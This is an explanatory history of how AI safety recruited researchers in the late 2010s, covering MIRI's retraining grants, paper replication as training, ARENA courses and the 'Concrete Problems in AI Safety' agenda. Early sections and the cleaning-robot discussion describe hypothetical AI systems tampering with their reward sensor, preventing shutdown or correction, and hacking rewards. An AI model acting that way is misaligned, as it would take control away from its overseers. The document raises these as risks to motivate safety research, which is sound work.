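# Recruiting for AI safety in the late 2010s: training people already worried about AI risk, or persuading machine learning researchers

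## Why AI safety was short of researchers after the rise of deep learning

AI safety research is technical work meant to make AI systems reliably do what their operators intend. Most people who did it in the 2010s were motivated by the concern that a sufficiently capable AI system might one day cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Between about 2015 and 2019 the field was tiny. It needed people who understood machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and also took this danger seriously, but there were few of them. An organisation that wanted more could teach machine learning to people who were already worried, or try to persuade people who already knew machine learning to take the danger seriously.

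A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote. In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples and a model with adjustable numbers, and a training procedure gradually changes the numbers until the model's outputs match the examples. To build a cat detector, for example, the programmer shows the model thousands of labelled photographs and never has to describe a cat. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, where each layer transforms the output of the one before it. These networks may contain millions of adjustable numbers, and from about 2012 they overtook older methods at recognising images and speech. But nobody can work out the learned rule by reading the numbers, so researchers mostly find out what a network does by testing it.

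Reinforcement learning uses a numerical score, called the reward, instead of labelled examples. The system acts, its environment returns a reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The AI company DeepMind built a well-known system that learned to play Atari video games by choosing controller inputs, with the game score as its reward.

### What people were worried about

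Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that made AI risk a priority in 2016, used the Atari player to explain the worry to lay readers. Inside a video game, the system can raise its score only by playing well. A far more capable system with access to the wider world could instead tamper with the sensor that reports its reward to make it always show the maximum, then prevent anyone from switching the system off or restoring the sensor. Mathematically, this is a correct solution to the problem the programmers set. Testing might never reveal it, because the strategy becomes available only once the system is capable enough and knows enough about its surroundings.

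The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most detailed version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to a 2015 Open Philanthropy investigation, Bostrom held that AI might pass quickly from roughly human ability to something much greater, and that the result could be an extremely powerful agent whose objectives conflict with human interests. His example is a factory AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which converts first the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. The example is exaggerated, but the reasoning applies widely because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and people need some of those resources to live. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, voiced similar concerns. In both men's accounts, the machine carries out exactly the flawed goal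 that people gave it, rather than misunderstanding its instructions.

Shortly before it began funding AI safety heavily, Open Philanthropy put the chance of "transformative" AI within twenty years at 10% or more. It defined this as AI with effects comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Its rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, and its case for the work rested mainly on the size of the stakes. The 2015 investigation had also listed ways the argument for the risk could fail. The argument requires a system that acts as an agent across a very broad range of domains, and narrower systems might change the world first. A system with a bad goal might also just set its own reward to the maximum and do nothing else significant.

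### Two communities with little overlap

The people most worried about AI risk mostly came from outside machine learning. Their oldest organisation was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* traces how a community grew up around it. Yudkowsky's posts on the economist Robin Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*, which began in 2006, provided early material for LessWrong. That site became the main forum of the "rationalists", who write about how to reason well and who discussed AI risk at length. From 2013 the community developed stronger ties with effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out where their money or careers will do the most good. The other early centre was Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at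 Oxford. Both organisations were small. MIRI took in about $1.2 million in 2014, and the Oxford institute ran on about $1 million a year.

In these years MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents. One problem was how an agent should judge a mathematical statement when it has no time to prove it. MIRI's researchers intended their results to hold for any advanced AI, whether or not it resembled the systems of the time. The work required logic and probability theory, and a person could do it well without ever having trained a neural network.

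The machine learning field had university departments, corporate laboratories and large budgets, but people there often dismissed concern about AI risk. Mark Zuckerberg did so publicly in 2017, and Russell complained that many critics attacked a scenario nobody serious had proposed, in which conscious machines come to hate people. In a survey of AI researchers reported by the rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, 63% rated work on the problem now as less valuable or much less valuable than work on other problems in the field, while about 8% rated it more valuable. Yet about 29% of the respondents gave better than a 60% chance that the "intelligence explosion" argument, which holds that AI that improves AI would soon far surpass people, was broadly correct. So a fair number of researchers thought the problem might be real, but that others should work on it or that it could wait.

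Inattention probably explains more of the shortage than hostility does. In early 2016 Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI and machine learning researchers outside its circle for a conversation, seeking out sceptics in particular, and 25 agreed. About three-quarters of those 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers in private laboratories. Strong sceptics were rarer than Open Philanthropy had expected, and most of the researchers had never spent much time on the question of AI risk. These conversations may have understated scepticism, because a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, and those who did talk had reason to be agreeable to a large potential funder. Grant applications also suggest latent interest. When the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, offered research grants in 2015 out of a $10 million gift from Elon Musk, it received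 over 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million in total. It is much harder to say how many applicants cared about catastrophe rather than grants, especially since the eligible topics included labour economics and the liability of self-driving cars.

Few people belonged to both the AI safety community and mainstream machine learning. Open Philanthropy observed in 2015 that very little of the attention to AI risk came from people with substantial machine learning expertise. A year later, it still found "fairly little intersection" between the staff of the safety organisations and experienced mainstream researchers.

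### How deep learning made this a recruitment problem

The gap had existed for years without much harm to research plans. As long as nobody could guess what advanced AI would look like, it was reasonable to work on mathematics that didn't depend on the type of system, and experiments on current software looked like a waste of time. Open Philanthropy had given weight to the argument that future techniques would differ so much from existing ones that current technical work would be irrelevant. The successes of deep learning weakened that argument. Existing neural networks were worth studying if powerful AI might arrive within a couple of decades and might be built from something like them.

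In 2016 MIRI opened a second line of research, led by Jessica Taylor, on the premise that future AI systems would probably look like stronger versions of present ones and that general AI was likely to arrive relatively soon. Taylor explained the reasoning in *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk at an effective altruism conference. She said she wasn't confident in either assumption but thought them plausible enough to deserve serious attention.

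One of her problems shows why the change of premise called for different people. Suppose a classifier learns to recognise cats from pictures of house cats and dogs only, and then meets a lion. People know that wild cats are cats, but nothing in the training pictures settles the matter. A safe system would notice the ambiguity and ask. Taylor described an existing mathematical treatment, "Knows What It Knows" learning, which works roughly like this:

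- The learner keeps a set of candidate rules that have all done well on the examples so far. Each rule gives a probability that a picture shows a cat.
- When a new picture arrives, the learner compares the candidates. If they agree to within a small margin ε, it answers. If they differ by more than ε, it declares the picture ambiguous, asks a person for the label, and uses the label to narrow the set.
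- It loses if it ever gives an answer that is off by more than ε. The aim is to avoid losing while asking for help only rarely.

The guarantee that a learner can win this game with high probability depends on two conditions. The true rule has to be among the candidates, which is unrealistic for anything as complicated as the world. The candidates also have to form a very simple family, such as a small finite set or a low-dimensional linear class. A deep network with millions of adjustable numbers is far more complex than that, so the guarantee didn't cover it, and the practical way to find out how a network treats lions was to train one and show it lions.

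Other safety questions could be studied in the same way. Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues had taken an image that a network correctly classified as a panda with 57% confidence and added a tiny perturbation, after which the network classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Researchers could study that failure and test remedies for it on existing systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda also from 2016, collected problems that could be studied with current methods. Taylor gave the example of a reinforcement learning system that must behave safely while it is still exploring its surroundings and doesn't yet know what is dangerous. Research of this kind, whether by experiment or by theory about trained models, is machine-learning-based safety work. MIRI continued to pursue agent foundations, but the machine learning work needed people who could choose an architecture,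 write the training code, find out why the model wasn't learning, and judge whether a result was new. Most of those people were in the machine learning community, which had paid little attention to AI safety.

### How small the field was

The best contemporary figures come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest article on the site of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. It estimates that organisations working explicitly on AI risk spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016), from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly puts funding at "well under $10 million a year". Some of the growth reflected higher salaries rather than more research. Several key researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI,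 then a young non-profit laboratory. The estimate assumes that an industry researcher costs $300,000 a year, so the same person doing the same work could add several times as much to the total after moving.

Headcounts show the shortage more clearly than funding does. AI Impacts estimated that, at the end of 2016, MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's deep learning team, had between half a person and one and a half. The main groups therefore had about a dozen people in total, and some academics worked on short grants elsewhere. A programme that trained five competent researchers would have enlarged those groups by more than a third. Any success rate from this period is also based on very few people.

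Wider counts depend on who is included. Wiblin, writing for 80,000 Hours, estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on making AI safe. A much later time series, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), originally gave about 50 full-time equivalents for 2015. Its author conceded that this was too high after a reader who had been around at the time recalled at most 30. The figure was inflated because the analysis assigned each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding. For 2025 it gives about 600 people in technical safety work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy. These are one person's estimates from staff pages and published output and could easily be far off, but on any plausible reading the field has grown at least tenfold since 2015.

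### The funder, and the two missing ingredients

Musk made a single large donation, but the steady money came from Open Philanthropy. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). That year it granted $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. When it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it claimed to have "jumpstarted" the field from 2015 onwards (Coefficient Giving, 2025). That claim calls for some caution, because the funder was describing its own importance and MIRI and the Oxford institute were at work well before 2015. Still, no other private donor of similar size focused on the problem in these years as Open Philanthropy did.

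Money alone didn't fix the shortage of researchers. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had more money than its staff had time to spend, and it saw few grants that were ready to make. It responded partly with field-building, which means spending money and effort to increase the number and quality of people working on a problem. It argued that a larger community of technically strong people could be valuable later even if their early research led nowhere. Its planned grants included "pipeline building", such as fellowships, to produce people who knew machine learning research deeply and also understood the risks well.

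That description calls for both skill and concern. A few people already had both. Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at the Silicon Valley AI lab of the Chinese company Baidu, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student at Stanford, were advising Open Philanthropy on AI risk by 2015. Almost everyone else had at most one, and recruiters had to supply what was missing.

Organisations taking the retraining route recruit people already worried about catastrophic AI risk and teach them machine learning, as MIRI later did with grants for the purpose. Those taking the conversion route recruit people already trained in machine learning and persuade or fund them to work on safety, as Open Philanthropy did with its grants to academics. Some of these recruits are established researchers, who have a publication record or a post in machine learning and usually a research programme to protect. Others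 are PhD students, early-career researchers who have the training but fewer commitments.

The two routes also leave a recruiter uncertain about different things. A recruiter can check skill fairly easily by seeing whether a person can get a model to train and by reading their papers and code. But when a worried person sets out to learn machine learning, nobody can be sure at the start that they will become good enough to do research. With a trained researcher, the recruiter is unsure about motive. Someone who accepts a safety grant may come to share the concern, or may simply find the problem interesting and the money useful, and the work can look much the same for the first year or two.

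## Teaching machine learning to people already worried about AI risk

People who took the retraining route were already worried about AI risk. They were typically programmers or mathematicians who had met the argument through effective altruism or the rationalist community. They had to find months of free time, learn machine learning, prove their new skill to an employer and get a job, and could fail or lose interest at any of these points. The public evidence on how this went in the late 2010s covers only a handful of people, and comes mainly from one small programme at MIRI and from two engineers who described their own careers at length.

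### Finding people and freeing their time

By 2018 MIRI was recruiting partly through invitation-only workshops for people with strong engineering backgrounds, which it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques. One participant, a software engineer from the self-driving-car company Cruise, joined MIRI's research staff. The two organisations also ran a summer fellows programme. MIRI reported in September 2018 that the programme had drawn over 170 applications for 30 places, compared with 50 for 20 places the year before. This suggests that a fair number of technically able people were interested, but the 2018 programme was more mathematical than the previous year's, and many of the applicants were probably better prepared for agent foundations than for training neural networks.

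Buck Shlegeris, a former software engineer who joined MIRI that year, did much of the recruiting. In a November 2019 question-and-answer thread, *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he said he split his time about equally between technical work and recruitment. He handled intake for a series of workshops on AI risk and did most of the technical interviews for MIRI's engineering jobs.

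Once a recruiter had found someone suitable, the next obstacle was usually that person's existing job. The fullest discussion of this is *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Catherine Olsson of Google Brain and Daniel Ziegler of OpenAI. Olsson guessed that most software developers could move into a role like hers, but thought many lacked the free time or savings to retrain. Someone could give up every other hobby for a month, or quit and live on savings, but a weekend here and there wouldn't be enough even to find out whether the work suited them.

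There were cheaper ways to get time to study. Large technology companies offered internal courses, and a manager might let an engineer spend a fifth of the week studying machine learning if it could help one of the team's products. A few effective altruist funders, such as the Long-Term Future Fund, also paid people to study. MIRI set up a programme specifically to fund study time for people it had already selected.

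### MIRI's retraining programme

The money came from a $150,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended in June 2018 (date from Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*). It was for stipends, structure and guidance for programmers and other technically skilled people who were considering a move into work on AI risk. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, MIRI thought a stipend would make it easier for "aligned individuals", meaning people who already shared the concern, to leave their jobs and work on safety full-time. MIRI expected each person to need three to six months.

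By September MIRI had made two grants. It took no formal applications, though anyone interested could email Shlegeris, who chose the recipients. This kept the programme easy to run and let him pick people he had already met and could judge. It probably also meant that capable programmers outside MIRI's circles never heard of it.

The only public account of the results seems to be a short reply that Buck Shlegeris wrote to a reader in November 2019. Three people had received grants, and he had come across all of them through MIRI's recruiting. One had not yet finished. The other two had, and both had replicated several papers in deep reinforcement learning. One of them then got a job working on AI safety. The other took a data science job and hoped to work on AI safety at some point.

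The teaching appears to have worked for both finishers, but one of them, the data scientist, did not go on to a safety job. Shlegeris didn't explain why. The data scientist might have failed interviews, found no suitable vacancy, or preferred the other job, and each would call for a different change to the programme. Two finishers are too few to estimate a success rate. It is also unclear whether the one who got a safety job needed the stipend to do so, since all three recipients were already in touch with MIRI's recruiter. There seems to be no later public report on the third recipient, or on whether the data scientist ever moved into safety work.

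MIRI made two grants within about three months of getting the money, then only one more in the next fourteen months, though it had only ever talked about helping "a few" people. Split three ways, the $150,000 comes to $50,000 each, which is generous for three to six months of living costs but not absurd for an engineer giving up a Silicon Valley salary. The stipends don't seem to be public, so it's unclear whether MIRI had money left over. If it did, suitable candidates, or Shlegeris's time to find them, were scarcer than funds.

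The same reader asked whether the programme was meant for someone who was excited about machine learning and might work on safety if the problems turned out to be interesting. Shlegeris answered that he was not targeting that kind of person, but that a machine learning enthusiast who was sceptical about AI safety and wanted to spend a few months engaging heavily with the arguments might be a good fit. He was therefore willing to fund some people who disagreed with him, as long as they took the question seriously. That seems a sensible criterion, because a person who can replicate deep reinforcement learning papers has plenty of options outside AI safety, and someone with only a mild interest in safety would have had little reason to turn them down.

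### Six weeks of study

Ziegler's case made the retraining route look fast. He had studied computer science at MIT and done undergraduate research in formal verification, where he helped prove mathematically that a file system would never lose a user's data. Through effective altruism he became convinced that AI would matter enormously, and he applied for machine learning PhDs as a way into safety research. Stanford admitted him, but he went on leave after two weeks, partly because of a medical false alarm and partly because he had a lot of machine learning to catch up on and no research plan of his own that he believed in.

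He had already won a place on one of the best PhD programmes in machine learning, so it would be wrong to call him a beginner. But two weeks at Stanford can't have taught him much, and by his own account he arrived with almost no experience of the subject. He did have a very strong background in computer science and some research experience in another field. His story is therefore decent evidence that someone with that background can pick up machine learning quickly, but much weaker evidence about the average programmer.

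After a couple of months off, Ziegler decided to become a research engineer, someone who builds and tests systems that researchers have proposed. He asked Dario Amodei, who by then led OpenAI's safety team, what to study. Amodei sent him a list of about fifty key papers in deep reinforcement learning that Joshua Achiam, a researcher on the team, had compiled. Ziegler and a housemate then spent about six weeks working through the list full-time, sometimes for twelve hours a day.

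Olsson turned this experience into a study plan for others, 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). It assumes a technical degree or comparable experience, and enough programming skill to pass a Google software engineering interview. The learner then goes through these steps:

- Take a short practical course in machine learning, if starting from nothing.
- Choose a subfield that a particular laboratory works on, such as deep reinforcement learning or defences against adversarial examples (the doctored images that fool a classifier), and send the team a concrete plan for comment.
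- Read a few dozen of the subfield's main papers and write working versions of a few of its basic algorithms.
- Apply for jobs.

Olsson expected the third step to take at least 200 hours of focused work. That is five weeks of full-time work, or most of a year for somebody who can spare five hours a week after work, so a stipend could matter a lot. The learner didn't need to invent anything or study safety at this stage. Olsson thought well-known algorithms were probably better to learn from.

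Ziegler and his housemate got through 20 to 30 of the papers on the list, spending about an hour and a half reading each one and half an hour discussing it. That took 40 to 60 hours in total, a small part of six such weeks. They spent nearly all the remaining time writing and fixing code.

### What replicating a paper teaches

Paper replication means rebuilding a published system from its description and matching its results. One of the systems Ziegler rebuilt was the deep Q-network, or DQN, the method behind DeepMind's Atari player. The network looks at the state of the game, s, and estimates for each possible action a number Q(s, a), the total reward the player can expect from then on. After each move the player receives a reward r and sees a new state s′. Training then pushes the old estimate towards

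r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This fits on one line, but it's awkward to get working. The target contains the network's own estimates, so early errors can reinforce each other, and a mistake in the code usually shows up only as a player that stays bad at the game.

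Ziegler and his housemate spent two to ten days on each algorithm. They tried it first on easy tasks such as balancing a simulated pole, then on harder ones such as the Atari game Breakout. They stopped working on some algorithms once the code more or less worked, but they continued with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) until they came close to the performance of OpenAI's published code. They spent a week of the PPO work on a single bug.

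The bug shows what this kind of practice is for. In PPO the network gives a probability p to each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turn out well. The network can settle on one action too early and stop exploring. A bonus for entropy, H = −Σ p log p, guards against this, because entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out and zero when one action has a probability of 1. In their code the entropy kept collapsing anyway. Eventually they turned the bonus up as far as it would go, and nothing changed. If the bonus had only been too small, turning it up would have had some effect, so they concluded that it wasn't connected to the training.

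The cause was a function in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, that calculated a number correctly but ignored one of its two inputs when working out how to adjust the network. The function measures the mismatch between a set of target probabilities and the network's own. A natural way to get the entropy from it is to supply the network's probabilities p as the targets too. If the function treats the targets as fixed, its adjustment signal for each action is the network's probability minus the target probability. Here the two are equal, so the signal is p − p = 0 whatever the size of the bonus. Ziegler didn't explicitly say he had done this, but it would explain exactly what he saw. The program didn't crash, and none of its lines looked wrong.

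Ordinary software engineers can often step through a program until they find where it goes wrong. Olsson pointed out that this doesn't work when a number comes out too big after a long training run. She relied instead on simple checks, such as whether a model could memorise its training examples. If it couldn't, there was no point in looking for subtler problems.

Papers also leave out details that matter. Ziegler's version of PPO scored well below the published results until he copied the way OpenAI's code converted the Atari screen to grey and combined successive frames. This change helped more than fixing some bugs had. Olsson had more success studying other people's code line by line than working from papers, and she worried that telling beginners to replicate a paper could leave them with no idea what to try next.

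Rahtz (2018) describes the other main difficulty in *Lessons learned reproducing a deep reinforcement learning paper*, which Olsson recommended to anyone wondering whether they would like the work. Each training run takes hours, and results are so unstable that a person may have to repeat the same run several times to know whether a change helped. This takes patience, and also computing power, which learners had to buy or rent for anything beyond simple problems. Rahtz tried replication because he had seen people recommend it as a way to improve, but it was not quite what he expected.

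The paper he chose, from OpenAI and DeepMind, was itself safety work that used machine learning. People watched two short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one, and the system learned a reward from their choices instead of using one written in advance. A few hundred comparisons were enough to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a score for. OpenAI's safety team was extending this work when Ziegler joined, so he had practiced something very close to the job.

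### The interview and the first job

OpenAI expected candidates for research engineering jobs to write TensorFlow code in the interview and talk sensibly about machine learning. Ziegler thought he got in mostly because of his performance there. Even so, his knowledge was "pretty shaky" after the six weeks, and he passed over some basics he didn't understand well. OpenAI and MIRI both made him offers. He chose OpenAI and started in May 2018 as the safety team's first research engineer.

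The six weeks cover only his preparation. He decided on the job in January and started it in May, and before that he had taken a couple of months off after leaving Stanford. Wiblin and Harris presented his route as a shortcut past a PhD that might have taken six years. That is partly fair, but including those months would make the comparison a little less dramatic. He also acknowledged that he could afford to go without a salary during that time.

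Replicating papers was also a way to demonstrate skill. Wiblin quoted Paul Christiano, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, who said a good test of a research engineer was whether they could properly implement a model from a paper within a set number of hours. Ziegler and Olsson were unsure what that number should be. Ziegler and his housemate had taken about two days to get the basics of an algorithm working, with one or the other of them at the keyboard for perhaps sixteen hours a day. Matching the published performance took more than a week. Olsson remembered an engineer at OpenAI who spent a month on a clean version of one algorithm. So a slow replication didn't necessarily mean someone was unsuited to the work.

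Ziegler knew of a couple of people who did trials on the OpenAI safety team but found machine learning too much of a pain and decided not to continue. He described them as smart and as good software engineers. One of them went to work for MIRI, which was hiring software engineers without asking for machine learning experience. Olsson more often saw people fail earlier, because they set out to "get good at ML" without a specific job in mind, read a lot, and ended up not prepared for any particular job.

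Olsson's career is a less clear example of the retraining route. She too had studied at MIT, then spent three years on a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University and disliked it. In spring 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman at OpenAI, whom she knew slightly, to ask about jobs. OpenAI gave her a trial project to do in the afternoons and evenings, which went well, and hired her as a software engineer. She had friends who were worried about AI, but she also wanted to get into a rising field with good pay and prestige, and was curious what the fuss was about. Most of her concern developed after she arrived and noticed how few people were thinking seriously about the long term, whereas MIRI's programme relied on people who were already worried.

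Olsson and Ziegler both attributed a lot to luck. Olsson said that if she had left her PhD in a different year, OpenAI wouldn't have been hiring people like her. Ziegler expected others to need somewhat longer than he had, and didn't think many people had tried. 80,000 Hours interviewed them because they had succeeded, and nobody seems to have counted the people who spent six weeks on the same papers and got no offer.

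### Why research judgement took longer

Olsson divided the skills needed for this work into four: ordinary software engineering, implementing machine learning algorithms, choosing research directions, and theory. Ziegler already had the first and spent his six weeks learning the second. A learner who implements DQN can compare its score with a published one and find out within days whether the code works. Someone who chooses a research question may wait months for a result, and even then has no published score to use in judging whether the question was worth asking.

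An engineer could also rely on other people's judgement. Ziegler had to decide which team's approach looked most promising, but he didn't have to come up with one himself. At OpenAI he mostly implemented ideas from Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, which left them more time to think. He estimated that perhaps three-quarters of a machine learning researcher's work was the same as an engineer's. The rest had troubled him at Stanford, where he could think of projects that "rhymed with AI safety", but none that he expected to make a big difference.

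Learning to do research was especially hard in AI safety. In an established field, researchers share questions, tools, and a rough sense of what counts as progress, so a newcomer can start with a small problem and learn by solving it. Olsson thought that research on adversarial examples had reached this stage by 2018, but that much of AI safety had not. Ziegler concluded that it was difficult to learn how to do research and how to work on AI safety at the same time, and that it could make sense to learn to do research in another subject first. Christiano had done so, with a PhD in theoretical computer science.

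This limited what a programme like MIRI's could achieve, because it could produce engineers, who are most useful when someone else has ideas for them to test. For the time being there was room for more engineers. Ziegler believed that if OpenAI hadn't hired him, the team would have been one engineer short for at least another six months. By the time of the interview a second research engineer had joined and a third was about to. But Olsson said her team at Google was already short of people who could supervise others, and more six-week courses wouldn't have fixed that.

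Open Philanthropy also funded a slower version of the route, which gave people more time to learn research. In 2018 it recommended about $159,000 in scholarships for two AI researchers to spend on tuition, living expenses and travel over two years of their degrees. It described the aim as supporting "value-aligned and qualified" people early in their careers, so it was again selecting for concern as well as ability. The scholarships averaged about $40,000 per person per year. The two-year total of about $80,000 each was somewhat more than an equal share of MIRI's grant, and it paid for university training instead of a few months of self-study. Open Philanthropy's grant page doesn't name the students, and there is no public account of what they went on to do that would allow a comparison with MIRI's recipients.

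### From individual grants to courses

In the 2020s, organised courses covered much of what Ziegler and his housemate had done on their own. One of the best documented is the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, or ARENA, in London. An early version lasted six weeks, but by 2024 the course had settled at five. Participants write code in pairs, with teaching assistants on hand to help when they get stuck on a bug. The course starts with an optional week on the basics of neural networks, followed by a week each on interpretability, in which participants try to work out what a network is computing internally, reinforcement learning, and testing language models for dangerous behaviour. It ends with a final project.

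The reinforcement learning week still includes DQN and PPO, two of the algorithms Ziegler had practised on. On the course that ended in June 2026, participants' average confidence in building a DQN agent rose from 3.3 out of 10 to 7.9, and for PPO it rose from 2.9 to 7.6. These are self-ratings, not test results, but the gains are large. ARENA also asked participants how long the whole curriculum would have taken them alone, and the average answer was about 9.6 weeks. One participant doubted that the course had taught the material much faster than self-study, and valued it mainly for the structure and motivation. These may be the more important benefit, since many of the failures Olsson had seen came from aimless reading.

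ARENA selects for technical ability and, like MIRI, for existing concern. It looks for people who are likely to work on AI safety rather than AI development in general, and it advertises mostly where people already know about the subject. It differs mainly in that Shlegeris chose from among people he had met, whereas ARENA used a coding test and interviews to fill the 30 places on its January 2026 course from about 370 applicants. The next course drew 571 applications; 27 people started it and 26 finished.

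The participants have changed as well. Seven of the 29 people on the January course were software engineers, and ARENA considered mid-career engineers who wanted to switch typical participants. Only one of the 26 people on the next course was working as a software engineer when it began. Twelve had a PhD or were studying for one, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships, so ARENA gave them further training in a field they had already entered.

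This makes the employment figures hard to interpret. Six people on the summer 2026 course had full-time safety jobs lined up at the end, but all six had received their offers before it started. Most of the eight people with offers at the end of ARENA's fifth course also had them at the beginning. In the January 2026 group, four people were in hiring processes on the last day, one of them as a direct result of the course, and nearly everyone else was applying or planning to. A survey on the last day misses jobs that people find later. ARENA says former participants have gone on to engineering jobs at Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, and at the British government's AI Security Institute, but it gives no numbers to show how often this happens.

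Teaching people in groups was probably cheaper per head than MIRI's grants. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program* (2024) records a grant to ARENA of £245,895 (about $318,000) in July 2024. If the grant paid only for the autumn 2024 course, it came to a little under $10,000 for each of the 33 participants. A course doesn't have to replace several months of salary, though, and participants still have to support themselves while they look for work. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program* puts the final figure for Open Philanthropy's funding of ARENA the next year at about $1.04 million, more than three times as much.

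Many people with jobs or families can't spend even five weeks in London. For this reason, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) runs part-time for fourteen weeks, as its paper *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes. Participants can keep their salaries, which addresses the problem MIRI had tried to solve with stipends.

Estimates of how long the switch takes have hardly changed. MIRI planned for three to six months in 2018, and a year later Shlegeris described the programme as three months of study. Some career advisers now say that an efficient, driven person from any of many backgrounds can switch within three months. That advice also covers jobs in policy and operations, which don't require debugging neural networks. In 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to Olsson's guide saying that engineers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide had implied. For technical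 work, three months of study is plausible, at least for a strong programmer, but getting hired can take much longer. Somebody who applied to ARENA's summer 2026 course when applications opened on 24 February would have finished four months later, on 26 June, and most participants still had to find a job.

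## Funding and persuading people already in machine learning

Professors and PhD students in machine learning already had the skills to do safety research and were already paid as researchers. Recruiters who tried to persuade them had to change what they worked on and, ideally, their reasons for working on it. The recruiters first restated the worry about catastrophe as a problem the field would recognise as its own. Then they talked to professors one at a time, offered some of them grants, brought grantees together at workshops, and eventually paid PhD students directly. They hoped that some of these researchers would keep choosing safety problems after the funding ended. Open Philanthropy paid for most of the efforts that left a public record, and its staff often explained their reasoning when they announced a grant.

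### Restating the worry as an engineering problem

The best-known restatement was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016), by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper is about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design of an AI system. The researchers thought that talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative, and that people could discuss accidents productively without it.

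"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated each of its five research problems with a mistake that an office-cleaning robot might make. The robot might break things on its way to a mess, or cover the mess up instead of cleaning it. It might throw away somebody's phone because it can't ask the staff about every object it finds. While it is still learning, it might push a wet mop into an electrical socket. If it learned its job in a factory, it might use chemicals that are too harsh for an office.

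The authors called the problem of breaking things "negative side effects". Suppose an engineer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The reward depends only on the box, so if the robot can save a second by knocking the vase over, it will. The engineer could subtract points for broken vases, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list everything in advance. A more general remedy is to charge the robot for any change to its surroundings. In its simplest form, the robot would maximise

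task reward − λ d(s, s₀),

where s₀ is the state of the room at the start, s is its state now, d measures how far apart the two are, and λ sets the price of a change.

This simple version fails because d goes up and the robot loses points whenever a person moves a chair, which gives the robot a reason to stop them. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing two futures instead, one in which the robot carries out its plan and one in which it stands still. If the person would move the chair in both futures, the robot no longer loses points for it. But a robot that suddenly stands still while carrying a heavy box may drop it, so doing nothing isn't always a harmless baseline. The result also depends on how the engineer describes the room, because a spinning fan can count either as a constant part of it or as something that constantly changes.

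Another proposal was to penalise the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. An existing measure called empowerment measures, in bits, how precisely an agent's actions can control what happens next, but it was a poor fit for this purpose. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not. A robot penalised for empowerment might also smash the vase straight away to remove the option of breaking it later.

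"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment in which an agent in a simple simulated world is rewarded for moving a block. Vases are scattered around in a new arrangement each time, and the experiment tests whether the agent learns to avoid them without being told to. A PhD student could start on that within days. A researcher with no interest in catastrophe would see an ordinary product defect, along with a missing definition, failed attempts to supply it, and a way to measure progress. A researcher who had read Bostrom would recognise the paperclip factory, which pursues one goal and is indifferent to everything else. Both could work on the same experiment without settling their disagreement about catastrophic risk.

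Amodei said in an interview with Conn (2016), published in *Transcript*, that he thought Bostrom's scenarios would come about through side effects and reward hacking in a system more powerful than people. He had read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. He disagreed with the AI safety community about tactics, because he wanted problems that he could test on real systems, learn from, and test again.

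Machine learning researchers received the paper well. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had publicly opposed long-term worries about AI, told a journalist that "these are the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had mostly objected to the subject's vagueness, and liked having a problem they could "write a paper on". Yet Etzioni had not accepted the larger concern. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, a 2018 blog post by jbkjr, quotes a New York Times account of a public argument in which he called worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. So the restatement could win a sceptic's approval for the research without changing his view of the danger.

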